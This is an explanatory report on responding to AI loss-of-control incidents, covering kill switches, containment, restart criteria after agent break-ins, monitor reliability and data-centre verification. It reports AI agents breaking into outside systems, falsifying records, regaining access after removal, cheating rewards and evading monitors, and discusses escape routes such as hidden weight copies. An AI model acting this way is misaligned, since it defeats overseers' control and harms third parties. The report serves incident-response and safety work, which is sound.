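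An agent may keep running after it loses access to its model. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that a harness can switch to another company's model when its first connection fails. His conclusion that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop goes too far, since the harness still needs a machine to run on and an account with the second company, and responders can try to shut down both. But he is right that a developer can't assume an agent has stopped just because it no longer calls the developer's model.

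### Computing power, networks and electricity

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in the same article that switching off one building could be "trivially easy" and might mean literally pulling a plug. But large AI services rarely depend on one building. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) notes that they run across many data centres, with backup systems that protect the work during an outage. If those systems automatically restart the work elsewhere, cutting power at one site may only move the agent to another. Responders should turn off automatic restarts before cutting power and, if they have time, save the machines' memory.

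*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready such controls are. It mainly covers a planned international halt to dangerous AI work, but many of the same controls would be useful in an emergency. A "high" rating means there are no technical hurdles, "medium" means significant work remains, and "low" means there is no working prototype.

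They rate data-centre controls as high, but controls built into chips or software as low. They call the ratings preliminary, and Sentry suggests that the low rating for chips may be becoming outdated. However, a product that helps a company stop its own agents is easier to build than one that lets a government restrict an uncooperative company.

HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an older proposal in which each chip would carry a digital licence that a regulator had to renew periodically and could revoke. The risk is that hackers would have a good reason to attack the licensing system, and a government could use it to stop projects it disliked.

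### Accidents and adversaries

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that the right measures depend on whether the system is working against the responders. He considers only catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No response plan will help if regaining control is impossible, so he recommends preventing such cases, for example by giving power stations a physical off switch that nobody can bypass by computer.

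He divides the extremely costly cases into two types. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In an accidental one, control fails for structural reasons, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise.

Circuit breakers are the appropriate response to accidents. They trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. Responding to adversaries requires escalation, a series of increasingly severe steps that people authorise and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher grades both kinds of response in three classes.

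| Class | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that need human approval |
| 1: significant limits | Dividing or closing networks, denying computing power, an international response | Shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency control of computing power |
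| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Most of the ten measures above belong to Class 0, which includes anything up to shutting down a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump from Class 0 to much broader restrictions, because an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve copies of the system in many places. The July break-in suggests that some incidents can fall between these two cases. The agents' actions affected several companies, but the models ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop them there.

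The break-in also shows how hard the two types are to tell apart. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to understand a test's scoring, which sounds accidental. But they also falsified records and regained access after responders had removed it, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how to recognise the difference during an incident. Until responders can tell, it seems safest to let the circuit breaker trip automatically but require a person to reset it.

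He proposes using each class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. This is a reasonable starting point, but unlike the threshold rule described earlier, it leaves out the probability that the alarm is real.

### What a delay costs

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent keeps starting copies of itself and its activity doubles every 6 hours.

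- After a 24-hour delay: 2^(24/6) = 2⁴ = 16 times the activity
- After a 72-hour delay: 2^(72/6) = 2¹² = 4,096 times the activity

Responders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. Activity that doubles every six hours grows at a continuous rate of ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.1155 an hour, so it shrinks only if they continuously remove more than about 11.6% of it per hour. If they removed one batch at the end of each hour, removing about 10.9% of the activity each time would be enough.

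Expressing the removal rate as a percentage makes the task look too easy, because a team can usually remove only a certain number of copies per hour. Suppose it can remove 50 an hour and the incident begins with 10 copies. The team can reduce the number as long as there are fewer than about 430 copies (50 divided by the hourly growth rate of 0.1155). Without any response, the copies would reach that number in about 33 hours, and a team that started later would fall further behind every hour.

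Fast growth is another reason to impose partial limits early. If a limit on computing power halved the growth rate, activity would double every 12 hours instead of every 6. Over a 72-hour delay, it would grow by a factor of 64 instead of 4,096.

Real growth would eventually slow, because each copy needs a machine to run on. The July agents didn't follow this pattern either, since their activity at Hugging Face fell over the weekend. The calculation shows why responders should plan for fast growth, but it doesn't predict how fast an incident would grow.

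### Stolen and published weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly published models from their framework because developers can't enforce most of the restrictions on them. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. A developer can take down the official download page, but this only prevents new downloads from that page.

The largest models need many expensive chips, so compute providers can still look for the stolen model and suspend the customers who run it. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that providers watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission. Providers can't stop a model small enough to run on a personal computer, so responders then have to concentrate on protecting its likely targets.

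In the optimistic case described by Barnett and colleagues, a rogue AI has spread to a few data centres that investigators can easily find. In their pessimistic case, it runs on personal computers or a network of hacked machines, and finding every copy may be effectively impossible. They suggest making it harder for the AI to spread, for example by requiring cloud companies, banks and online job platforms to check who their customers are.

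Technical safeguards built into model weights aren't ready. Barnett and colleagues give a low rating to models that run only on particular hardware and to models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. They rate access controls and limits on open release highly, but both work only before the weights get out. A developer that is unsure about a model should therefore be much more cautious about publishing its weights than about offering it through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access.

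Dormant copies of the system could also survive a network shutdown, so the end of visible activity doesn't prove that none remain. Gruetzemacher imagines an adversarial system that hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a program that restarts it when the news reports that restrictions are ending. This is speculative, and running a large model across such devices would be very slow. But stolen weights on an ordinary hard drive would survive a shutdown too.

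### Incidents in several countries

A developer that controls its own servers can withdraw a model worldwide, but a government can directly compel only the companies within its reach. Countries that act at different times may achieve little. In the example above, if one country immediately removed half the copies and another took 24 hours to remove the rest, there would be eight times as many copies just before the second removal as at the start.

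China has similar measures available. Its September 2025 guidelines for emergencies in generative AI services cover four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers restrict dangerous models and that compute providers suspend the hardware. A government can also restrict the use of software it can't recall. In early 2026, Chinese regulators did this with OpenClaw, an openly available AI agent, at government agencies and state-owned companies because of data-security concerns.

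These similarities would make a joint response easier to organise, but someone would still have to tell the other country which model, machines or accounts to look for. Gruetzemacher lists among the main limitations of his framework that it doesn't discuss international coordination.

### Last-resort global measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could use alone, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer finds none of them reliable.

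The first is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strongly affecting just 10% of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, the walls of a data centre might protect the computers inside, while the pulse could destroy power grids that people need to survive. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

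The second option is to shut down the internet. A complete shutdown would take too long to be useful, because the network has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables with many different owners. Disabling the most important connections could disrupt most traffic and slow the AI's spread, but it would also disrupt banking, public safety and the communications responders use.

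The third option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. This would do less damage if it worked, but nobody knows whether it would, and the hunter could itself get out of control. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, adds that an effective hunter would probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting. He thinks such programs would be more useful for removing an AI that responders had already contained.

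Vermeer's analysis is preliminary and assumes an extreme scenario, so little of it applies to ordinary incidents. When responders know where the AI is running, he considers it better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region. His results are still a good reason to work on these narrower measures, because there is no dependable global shutdown to fall back on if they fail.

### Keeping hospitals and utilities running

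A hospital or electricity company that depends on a model may suffer more from its sudden withdrawal than from the original incident. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and such customers to write a fallback into their contracts. The customer could keep access through an allowlist, or switch to an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators.

The right choice depends on what has gone wrong. An allowlist keeps a hospital's service running during an attack by other customers, but it is dangerous if the model is giving wrong answers. A second company's model avoids a fault specific to the first. However, the hospital has to test it beforehand, and the second company may not have enough capacity for everyone who switches on the same day. Ordinary software and human operators are slower, but they don't depend on any AI company.

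Manual operation requires preparation beyond a line in a contract. Staff need current records they can read without the AI system, and enough practice to do the work themselves. Gruetzemacher warns that people may lose these skills as they come to rely on AI. Staff also need a list of what to do first. For example, if a hospital's AI system sorts 600 referrals a day and staff can sort only 150 by hand, 450 will be left over every day, so the urgent cases have to be easy to find without the system.

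Equipment that takes instructions from an AI system also needs a safe state. A pump, for example, should continue at a safe setting or stop safely when the instructions cease. O'Brien and colleagues think it is better to keep AI out of some decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, than to rely on a fallback.

During a shutdown, the developer should contact safety-critical customers first, and an agency such as CISA could coordinate the fallback when critical infrastructure is involved. Contracts can hinder a shutdown, because many guarantee that a service will be available for a minimum share of the time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend including emergency exceptions in these contracts, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early.

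Good fallbacks also make it reasonable to shut a system down sooner. In the earlier example, the developer needed a 4.75% chance that the alarm was real before moving from a $1m restriction to a $20m shutdown. If fallbacks cut the shutdown's cost to $5m, the developer would pay an extra $4m to avert the same extra $400m of damage, and the threshold would fall to 1%.

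## Deciding when to restart

A developer that restarts too early may have to handle the same emergency twice. This happened to OpenAI in July, when agents got past the rebuilt package server within two days.

The federal *Key Practices* recommend a more careful procedure. According to National Law Review, a developer should complete these steps before its agents run again:

1. Rebuild from verified copies of the model weights, harness code, machine images and tool settings.
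2. Patch any weakness the agent used, or report it to whoever can.
3. Test that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.
4. Check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and write a report on the incident.

The agencies also advise developers to resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, as The Vanguard USA reports.

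### From rebuilding to sign-off

A verified copy is one that responders can show is unchanged, for example by matching its hash to one the company stored elsewhere before the incident. A recent backup isn't enough, because an agent may already have left something in it, such as keys for later agents to use.

The weakness may be in the task as well as the software. Many of the July agents had impossible tasks, and agents in that position often look for other ways to complete the task, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic, whose own models broke into outside systems during misconfigured tests, now asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution.

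Anthropic also wants every prompt to state which systems are off limits. This is worth doing but is a weak fix on its own. When Anthropic replayed one of its incidents, a reminder of the limits stopped the model 90% of the time if the model had just read it, but only 40% of the time after three more turns.

A shutdown test should cover the whole chain from alert to stop. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false before a pause is due. Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the teams are "expected to pause the activity". The alert of 27 June showed why this difference matters. A drill should therefore check what happens when nobody makes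 a decision.

The agent also needs a working way to stop. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness kept it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into an outsider's machine.

The last step is to have someone sign for the remaining risk, which gives that person a good reason to ask what the tests didn't cover. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their August restarts, they didn't name anyone who had accepted that risk, though they may have internal records of it.

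### Repairing a model during training

If an incident happens during training, the repair can change the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The tasks, tools and scoring make up an RL environment. If an agent breaks out of the environment and finds the answer online, it may still get full marks, and further training will make break-outs more likely. Penalising every break-out that a monitor detects is also risky, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of staying inside the environment.

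The *Key Practices* call for "training-safe recovery", a repair that neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes future misconduct harder to detect.

The cleanest method is to return to a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour, fix the environment and train again. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and it was adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. This method wastes little training only if the developer notices the problem quickly. Anthropic didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training, when returning to an earlier checkpoint could have meant discarding most of the run.

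A developer can also discard each attempt that a monitor flags, so that it earns neither a reward nor a penalty. However, break-outs that the monitor misses still earn rewards, so training gradually favours the kinds it can't detect. Anthropic says it modified the monitor in its RL environments to avoid giving the model a reason to evade the monitor. It would still make sense for people to read a random sample of unflagged attempts.

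Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April the company froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. During the reviews, staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

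To test how much these faults matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In a simplified simulation of the July break-in, this model attacked the imitation Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. This result is a good reason to repair a faulty environment before resuming training in it, although one specially trained model in a simulation can't show how often such environments cause real attacks.

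### What a replay proves

Suppose a developer replays an incident 60 times, and the new monitor catches it every time. The monitor could still have a small miss rate that, by chance, didn't show up in the replays. If it missed 5% of such incidents, the chance of 60 catches in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%.

- No misses in 60 replays: miss rate below about 5%
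- No misses in 300 replays: miss rate below about 1%
- One miss in 60 replays: miss rate below about 7.7%

Dividing 3 by the number of replays without a miss gives a rough upper limit on the monitor's miss rate. At a miss rate of 5%, a monitor would miss about 60 of the 1,200 agents that used the July message board. That may be acceptable if one alert stops the whole test, but not if the monitor has to block each agent separately.

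The calculation assumes that the replays are independent and represent the incidents the monitor will face. Playing the same recording to the monitor 60 times doesn't provide 60 independent tests, because the monitor will usually give the same answer. Repeating a varied set of scenarios can cause the same problem. For example, Anthropic measured one kind of misbehaviour with 60 runs per model version, using 12 scenarios run five times each. If a developer tested a monitor this way and each scenario always gave the same result, the 60 runs would be equivalent to 12 tests. With no misses, the developer could conclude only that the miss rate was below about 22%.

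A recording also can't show what an agent does after a control blocks it. In a limited number of tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks. Developers can observe this by letting the model act again in a simulation, but the model may notice that it is in one. In one such simulation, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

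OpenAI had the opposite result with Astra, a more capable model it was preparing for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company put tempting security systems around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra might have recognised the trap. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give the number of tests, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on how often Astra would try.

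### Why the next incident may differ

Anthropic checked whether two existing controls would have caught three of its incidents. The first is the auto mode in its programming tool Claude Code, which can block a risky action before it runs. The second is a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Would the later review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
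| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package | 66% | Probably not: it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 55% | Yes: it flagged about half the actions during the attack |
| A research model breaks into outsiders' accounts | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The results varied widely across the three incidents, even though all three happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A developer that replayed only the Opus 4.7 incident would have concluded that both controls worked. The review failed on Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions. A restart test should therefore include a monitor that receives only the agent's actions.

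Developers also need to look for earlier cases of the same fault. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident, the one from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the fourth incident after announcing that most of the paused work was running again.

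Red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack the defences to test them, can find weaknesses that no past incident involved. It is also risky, because an AI agent trying to escape may succeed. Anthropic advises partners to do red-teaming without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

### The pauses and their conditions

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work after the summer's incidents. Their announcements give these conditions for restarting it:

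| Paused work | Length | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger isolation, attacks on its own defences, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements; more evidence that the model behaves as intended |
| OpenAI: RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September, until 1 October | Repair of flaws found by red-teaming; no live internet access |
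| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Over by 31 August | Sealed sandboxes, live monitoring, clear limits on each task |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A new monitor, or manual review of the environment |

The September pause began about three weeks after the August restart, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had said in August that it designed its new controls so that no single compromise would give an agent unauthorised internet access. Either the controls did not yet cover that model's environment, or they failed there. OpenAI did not announce the end of the pause until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

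Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. After repairs, OpenAI reported no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

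OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages, and will continue to do so until better safeguards justify wider internet access. It hasn't explained what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Most of the conditions describe work to be done but include no score or test result that would show it was finished. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. Anthropic has given METR wide access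 for an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, but most of the paused work resumed before METR could report its findings.

### A safety case for resuming

A developer could make its conditions easier to check by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to developing a model, including training it. Ortega's national security case is similar, but mainly concerns models that a company is about to release.

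For a training run, the developer might claim that agents can't reach the internet, that staff can stop the run within an hour of an alert, and that the environments don't reward agents for breaking out. The evidence could be red-team results, a timed drill and a fresh review of each environment. The developer should also state in the case what would disprove each claim. If an agent then reached the internet through a configuration error, the developer would stop the run under a rule it had already accepted.

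The main advantage of a safety case is that an outside reviewer can dispute a particular claim in it, which is difficult when a company says only that it has put new requirements in place. However, a safety case doesn't make weak evidence stronger, and a developer can still leave out an awkward possibility.

### How long to wait

Another week of pause is worthwhile if it prevents more expected damage than it costs. If each week costs $50m and a second incident would do $2bn of damage, another week is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a second incident by more than 2.5 percentage points.

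- First week, risk falls from 20% to 10%: $200m of expected damage prevented
- Second week, risk falls from 10% to 6%: $80m prevented
- Third week, risk falls from 6% to 4%: $40m prevented

The developer should restart after two weeks. A developer that bore only a tenth of the damage would have no financial reason to pause, because even the first week of the pause would save it only $20m.

The real costs are mostly secret. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the July break-in probably cost OpenAI between $4m and $15m, not counting delayed research. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors.

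A week's pause reduces the risk only if engineers use it to find and repair faults. OpenAI red-teamed its systems in August too, and still had to stop again in September, so a longer August pause with the same tests might have achieved nothing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of setting a fixed delay. This seems right, but a company under commercial pressure can lower the standard, so it should set the standard before it knows how long the repairs will take.

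Restarting in stages reduces the amount of work a pause delays. OpenAI moved safety research to its secure environments first, and Anthropic resumed most RL training while holding back the riskiest environments. Even so, a developer that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful one. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its controls, but withdrew the promise in February. Both companies still paused some work that summer, so competition doesn't rule out pauses of a few weeks. Neither has yet had to decide whether to keep its most important training run stopped for several months.

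## Tools for checking what an AI data centre is doing

When OpenAI and Anthropic restarted their paused work, outsiders had almost no way to check what was running in the companies' data centres. Verification tools could fill this gap by letting an inspector test an operator's claims independently. Researchers designed most of these tools for treaties, such as an agreement between rival countries to release powerful models only after certain tests.

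Operators have good reason not to show inspectors everything, because their machines hold model weights, customers' messages and business secrets that a rival country's inspector might steal. Several of the tools therefore let inspectors check an operator's records without reading them. The operator first hands over hashes of these records, so it can't secretly change them later. The records stay in the data centre, and the inspector gets only a verdict on a few samples.

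Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four checks:

- the operator describes its declared work accurately
- the declared work follows the rules
- the declared data centres do no undeclared work
- there are no hidden data centres.

Most tools help with only one or two of these.

| Tool | What goes in | What an inspector learns | What stays secret | Readiness in late 2026 |
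|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location check | Sales records; timed, signed replies from chips | Roughly where each registered chip is | What the chip is running | Probably feasible; no public field test of accuracy |
| Attestation | A chip's signed statement about its software | Which software and model the chip loaded | Weights and customer data | In commercial use, but rival countries can't rely on it |
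| Network tap | Hashes of traffic entering and leaving | Whether the operator's records match the traffic | The traffic itself | Parts on sale; secure version only designed |
| Power and chip telemetry | Electricity use, chip activity, temperature | Roughly how much work the chips did, and what kind | Models and data | Early demonstrations |
| Recomputation | Logged inputs, outputs and settings | Whether sampled work happened as logged | Everything except the verdict | Exact match shown for a small model; pilot under way |
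| Proof of memory erasure | A random starting value, timed replies | Whether the memory holds anything else | What was there before | Tested on small hardware |
| Inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Visits and testimony | Missing chips, tampering, hidden sites | Whatever the access rules protect | Usable now; success depends on people |

### What the main studies assume

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes conditions that make verification hard. It assumes that developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

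Under these assumptions, they conclude that countries can't yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. One way would be to install specialised monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where machines could examine confidential records. They are less confident about verifying agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies, rating this "no" today and "maybe" after five years.

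Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They found six largely independent ways to verify compliance: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They claim that each could eventually be enough by itself, but they expect operators to be able to get around the first three until engineers solve a long list of problems. They consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusions may not apply to an incident that lasts a weekend.

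As with monitors and rechecks, combining two approaches adds less protection if both can fail for the same reason. Taps and power sensors probably both need a small set of trusted computers to analyze their evidence, so somebody who corrupted those computers could defeat both at once.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has studied the subject since at least 2024, when Scher and Thiergart published an overview of verification mechanisms. One of their ideas was to use external network equipment to limit how fast machines could exchange data, so that the machines could do only some kinds of AI work.

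MIRI's newer reference architecture, Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes more specifically how the parts of a system would fit together. Cankaya assumes that the operator and the inspector each represent a hostile country with excellent hackers. He wants equipment that can be added to existing data centres within weeks or months and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

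He also assumes that a cheating country wants to avoid being caught. This makes verification much easier, because an inspector only needs a good chance of noticing a violation, rather than a way to prevent every one. The assumption is reasonable for a government that values a treaty, but it wouldn't hold for one about to abandon the treaty.

### Where the chips are

A chip registry lists each advanced chip's serial number, owner and declared location. Manufacturers and buyers would supply the entries. An owner could cheat by moving chips without updating the registry, or by buying them through a front company. A location check tests whether an entry is still true:

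1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply to a server's message arrives 10 ms after the message was sent, the signal had at most 5 ms to travel each way, so the chip is no more than 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delays. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Timing replies to several servers narrows the chip's location to the area where the circles around those servers, each drawn at the maximum distance, overlap.

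For example, Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 26 ms to travel there and back. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 ms, the chip can't be in Shenzhen. The method is less useful near a border. If a data centre is 100 km from one, a server beside the data centre has to receive the reply within 1 ms to show that the chip is on the right side.

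A stolen key defeats the check. The calculation locates the machine that signed the reply, which is the chip only if no other machine has the key. A smuggler who had copied the key could put it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would reply on time with a valid signature while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Without a copy of the key, the smuggler would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and back, and the extra 26 ms would reveal that the chip was not in Singapore.

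Inspectors need to visit some sites and look for the actual chips. Even a perfect location check would not reveal what a chip was doing or find chips that nobody had registered.

### Chip-location laws

In the United States, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

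News reports disagree about what the Chip Security Act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relying on a congressional press release, reports that the Commerce Department would have to implement location verification. ZDNet Korea describes a lighter rule that would not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch.

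*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage from the committee's text requiring exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion. Periodic audits at the buyer's site count as one. The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the requirement and would choose the method, so the law could lead to timed signals from chips all over the world or only to a programme of site visits.

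Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or unannounced. This is a good point, because a buyer that knows the audit date can borrow chips or hide evidence.

Companies also disagree about what is technically possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. A sponsor's memory of a private conversation is weaker evidence than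 a public test, but Foster's account is believable because the location check needs only a protected key and a clock.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but it probably will. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it, with few changes, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

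### Attestation by the chip

Attestation relies on security features that many processors already have. When a machine starts, the chip checks each piece of software before running it. It then calculates a hash of the software and, if necessary, the model, and signs the hash with its key. The inspector compares the hash with a list of approved versions. A related feature, confidential computing, keeps the work in a protected area of the chip so that even the machine's owner can't easily read or change it. The inspector can then learn which model is running without seeing the weights.

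Companies already use some of these features for ordinary security. Baker and colleagues think the features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what chips are doing. The signing key is again a weakness, because a thief who copied it could sign false statements. Operators might also have to replace older chips whose security is too weak.

It is even harder to know whether the chip itself can be trusted. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any components. The change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He also notes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two nuclear powers can both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

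He therefore wants the field to give this goal very low priority. That seems right for a treaty between the United States and China but too pessimistic for other uses. When a company wants to prove something to its own government, that government doesn't usually see the chip's designer as an enemy.

### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The simplest kind is a piece of fused glass that splits the light in an optical fibre, so that one copy continues to its destination and the other goes to a recording device. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would work like this:

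1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet where a sender could hide a message, such as freely chosen numbers in its header. It also evens out the timing.
2. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the inspector, while the operator stores the original data.
3. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can check that no secrets are leaking.
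4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility.

An operator that can't produce the data fails the check. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can repeat the calculations on its own. They only need to agree that the glass parts are harmless, which they can check with a microscope.

The tap can monitor only the data that passes through it, so an operator could still do forbidden work inside the data centre, although it would have trouble getting the results out. It might try to send them by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors can realistically reduce such hidden channels to less than a few kilobits per second, but not to zero.

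Copying a terabyte of model weights over a channel limited to one kilobit per second would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 10 million characters of text a day, enough for many answers from a secretly used model. The limit therefore protects well against the theft of a large model but much less well against its secret use.

Much of the hardware for a secure network tap is already on sale. The German stock exchange uses network taps to record trading data, and Cankaya and colleagues report in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that existing equipment can read and hash traffic at 800 gigabits per second. The complete secure tap exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

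This system is meant mainly for data centres that answer customers' requests. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other. Inspectors would have to treat the whole group of machines as one unit or tap the much faster internal cables. Engineers are still testing whether the glass splitters work well enough on those cables. The operator would also have to store the original traffic, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the agreement required.

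### Power and chip telemetry

Power meters offer a rough check on the total amount of work. If the declared jobs account for only 70% of a data centre's electricity, the inspector can ask about the rest. Telemetry from the chips adds details such as memory use, clock speed and temperature. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li gave a language model this kind of data and had it classify the work as training or ordinary use and estimate the size of the model running on the chips. He doesn't give an error rate.

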